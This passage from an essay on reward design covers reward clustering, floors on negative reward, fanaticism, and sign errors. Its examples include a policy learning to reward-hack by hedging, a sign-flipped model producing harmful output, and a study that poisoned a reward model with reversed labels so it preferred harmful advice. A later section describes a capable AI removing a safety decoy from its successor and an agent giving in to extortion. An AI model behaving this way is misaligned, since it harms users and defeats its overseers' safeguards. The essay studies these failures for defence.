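Viswanathan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model against four reward models. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, the average mathematics score with one reward model fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs failed. The drop did not count as significant because the spread between runs was too wide.

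They also built a reward model that mostly rewarded following instructions but partly rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of its training data favoured hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at the task. Clustering limited this. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well when 10% of the data favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%. Making scores coarser evidently doesn't always help, and it matters where the cuts fall.

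Clustering can also treat unequal answers as equal. On a test of questions with several correct answers, it raised one reward model's specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. The researchers set Δ to 10 for two of the reward models. In the earlier example of a reward model trained on comparisons with 99% agreement, a serious harm and a catastrophe scored only 4.6 points apart. With Δ at 10, clustering would probably treat the two as equal if they were the only outcomes in the group.

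Even when clustering separates all four outcomes, their rewards become 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent trained on those rewards would accept a 3.3% risk of catastrophe to eliminate a 10% risk of minor failure. Under the designer's scale, it would accept a risk of only about 0.02%. The experiments covered instruction-following and mathematics, where losing the designer's scale matters little. The researchers chose Δ using 13 handwritten prompts with labels showing which answers were equally good. A designer worried about harm could add pairs of harmful answers and choose a Δ that separates them.

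### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Without a floor on negative reward, very unlikely disasters can dominate an agent's decisions. Suppose an action is worth +1, but the agent can't rule out a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that it leads to a loss of 10³⁰ points. The expected loss is 10¹⁰ points, so the agent doesn't take the action. A similar disaster is conceivable for almost any action, so the agent's choices would depend on guesses about probabilities that nobody can check.

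The four-outcome example doesn't have this problem, because no outcome scores below -1000 and a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe lowers the expected score by only 0.001 points. Agents that learn purely from experience will rarely have it either. It mainly affects agents that plan using estimated probabilities.

Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines a negative version: for any finite loss and any nonzero probability, however small, there is a larger finite loss so bad that it is better to accept the first loss for certain than to risk the second at that probability.

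*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

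A theory of value must therefore accept such long shots, reject some trade however much it offers, or deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same choice arises for losses. An agent that maximises expected value can avoid negative fanaticism only by having a lower bound, or floor, on value.

For example, a designer could score a loss of L points as

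−1000 × L / (1000 + L).

A loss of 10 then scores -9.9, and no loss can score below -1000. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of any loss, however large, lowers the expected score by at most 10⁻¹⁷ points, so very unlikely disasters no longer dominate the expected score.

The drawback is that the agent becomes nearly indifferent between very large losses. A loss of a million scores about -999.0 and a loss of a billion about -999.999, so the agent would give up only about 1 point to keep the first from becoming the second. It would also take wild gambles to escape a large loss, which Beckstead and Thomas consider especially implausible.

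A bound also makes the importance of an action depend on events the agent can't affect. Suppose the score covers all the harm in the world. Preventing a loss of 10 is worth 9.9 points if there has been no other harm, but only about 0.00001 if losses elsewhere already total a million. Beckstead and Thomas regard this kind of dependence on distant places and times as a serious objection to bounded value.

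Russell replies that the principle behind this objection is also a problem for fanaticism. Lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in every case, so W is better than either. If distant lives never affect which option is better, two copies of W must be better than X and Y together. But Russell shows how to link X and Y with an extra coin toss so that together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. He finds that weaker versions of the principle still support fanaticism, and he doesn't conclude that it is false.

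Unlimited losses lead to other paradoxes. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of losing 2 points, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8 and so on. Its expected loss is infinite, so an agent would rather accept any of the gamble's possible losses for certain than take the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatical theories face this kind of problem even if they don't use expected value.

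Wilkinson (2022) accepts fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts people's intuitions about small risks. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. A designer who adds a floor because small risks feel negligible could be making the same mistake.

These philosophers disagree about unlimited value, but a designer can often avoid the worst problems of both positions by setting the floor low enough. If rewards are linear down to a floor of -1000, all four outcomes keep their original rewards, and an imagined loss of 10³⁰ counts no more than a catastrophe. The agent is then indifferent only between outcomes worse than any the designer described.

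### When the sign is wrong

A programming error can reverse a reward, so that training reinforces what the designer wanted to avoid. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case at OpenAI in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward for a language model being trained to continue texts in a positive tone. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model kept writing natural language.

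The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found "not gibberish but maximally bad output" when it had finished. They suggest giving the people who rate outputs a way to stop training.

A floor would make such an error less dangerous. In the earlier policy, 30% of outcomes are minor failures and 5% are catastrophes. If the sign of the clipped rewards flips, both failures get +1. The gradient is +0.39 for the minor failure and +0.065 for the catastrophe, so training mostly increases minor failures. If the sign of the original rewards flips, the catastrophe gets +1000. The gradient is then about +47.5 for the catastrophe and -14.6 for the minor failure, so training pushes the policy toward catastrophes.

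The floor protects against a flipped reward sign, but when the code is correct, it also removes the agent's reason to avoid catastrophes more than minor failures. Testing the sign before training has a smaller downside. Scoring a few outputs of known quality would reveal the error, and so would having a person watch the early results.

A test of the reward model has to include harmful outputs, because a general benchmark can miss a reversed preference. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with a reward model that always scored sound advice above harmful advice in their tests. They trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers with the labels reversed. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 86% to 97% of pairs on seven other subjects, such as law and home safety, but its score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8 to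 about 79. A floor on negative reward would not have prevented this, since the model would still have scored harmful answers above sound ones.

### Fates worse than death, and threats

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) applies the argument about reversed signs to a future AI far more capable than people, and considers outcomes worse than everyone's death. An AI that contained a complete and accurate description of human values would also contain a description of the worst possible world, and a single reversed sign could make that world its goal. An AI without such a description of human values might still kill everyone by mistake, but it would be much less likely to create something worse.

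A designer could try to guard against a sign error by adding a decoy. The AI's goal would then rank something harmless as the worst possible event, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the sign of the goal flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper. Yudkowsky rejects this version because a capable AI would realise that the event is a danger only because its own goals rate it as bad, and would remove the decoy when designing its successor. The decoy also fails if the error reverses only the part of the goal that describes human values.

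Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goals. The AI would have a limited task and avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved, which would rule out terrible effects without describing them. If people train it with labelled examples, they could give death and anything worse the same "bad" label, deliberately setting a floor on how badly an outcome can score. He warns, however, that simple errors might still leave the AI with the full scale of human values.

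The same reasoning applies to extortion. Suppose someone threatens a catastrophe, and the agent estimates a 10% chance that the catastrophe will happen if it refuses to cooperate. On the designer's scale, avoiding this risk is worth about 100 points, so the agent would cause nine serious harms to satisfy the extortioner. With a floor at -10, avoiding the risk is worth only 1 point, and the agent would refuse to cause even one serious harm. The extortioner would have no reason to threaten a catastrophe, because threatening a serious harm would work just as well.

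However, a 10% risk of catastrophe from an accident would also lower this agent's expected reward by only 1 point, so it would neglect precautions. The limit weakens the agent's response to both threats and accidents. A dependable rule against giving in to threats would change only its response to threats, and Yudkowsky raises extortion as a concern when designers aren't sure the AI has such protection.

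His arguments are thought experiments about AI systems that don't yet exist. He sets the limit on negative reward at the death of everyone, so his arguments are no reason to score an ordinary mistake the same as a fatal accident.

### Where to put the floor

Whether a reward floor is sensible depends on whether the outcomes that would score below it differ in ways that matter, whether anyone can measure the differences, and whether the agent can influence which one happens.

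A floor on negative reward loses nothing if the differences between bad outcomes don't matter, as with the margin of defeat in Go. If the differences matter but are poorly measured, a few broad levels may work better than precise scores. The classifier that recognised only 64% of severe harms is too unreliable for fine distinctions, which is a reason to use fewer levels, but even three levels preserve more information about severity than a single one.

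When the agent can't influence whether a bad outcome becomes catastrophic, the best single score for both is usually their probability-weighted average. Suppose a delivery robot can avoid collisions, but once one happens, chance alone decides how bad it is. 99% of collisions cause serious harm (-10), and 1% are catastrophes (-1000). Clipping at -10 would give every collision about half the average penalty under the original rewards. A fixed penalty of -19.9 keeps that average but removes the variation, so training is more stable and the robot still has the right incentive to avoid collisions.

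But if the robot can make collisions milder by driving slowly, a fixed penalty would give it no reason to brake before a collision it can no longer avoid.
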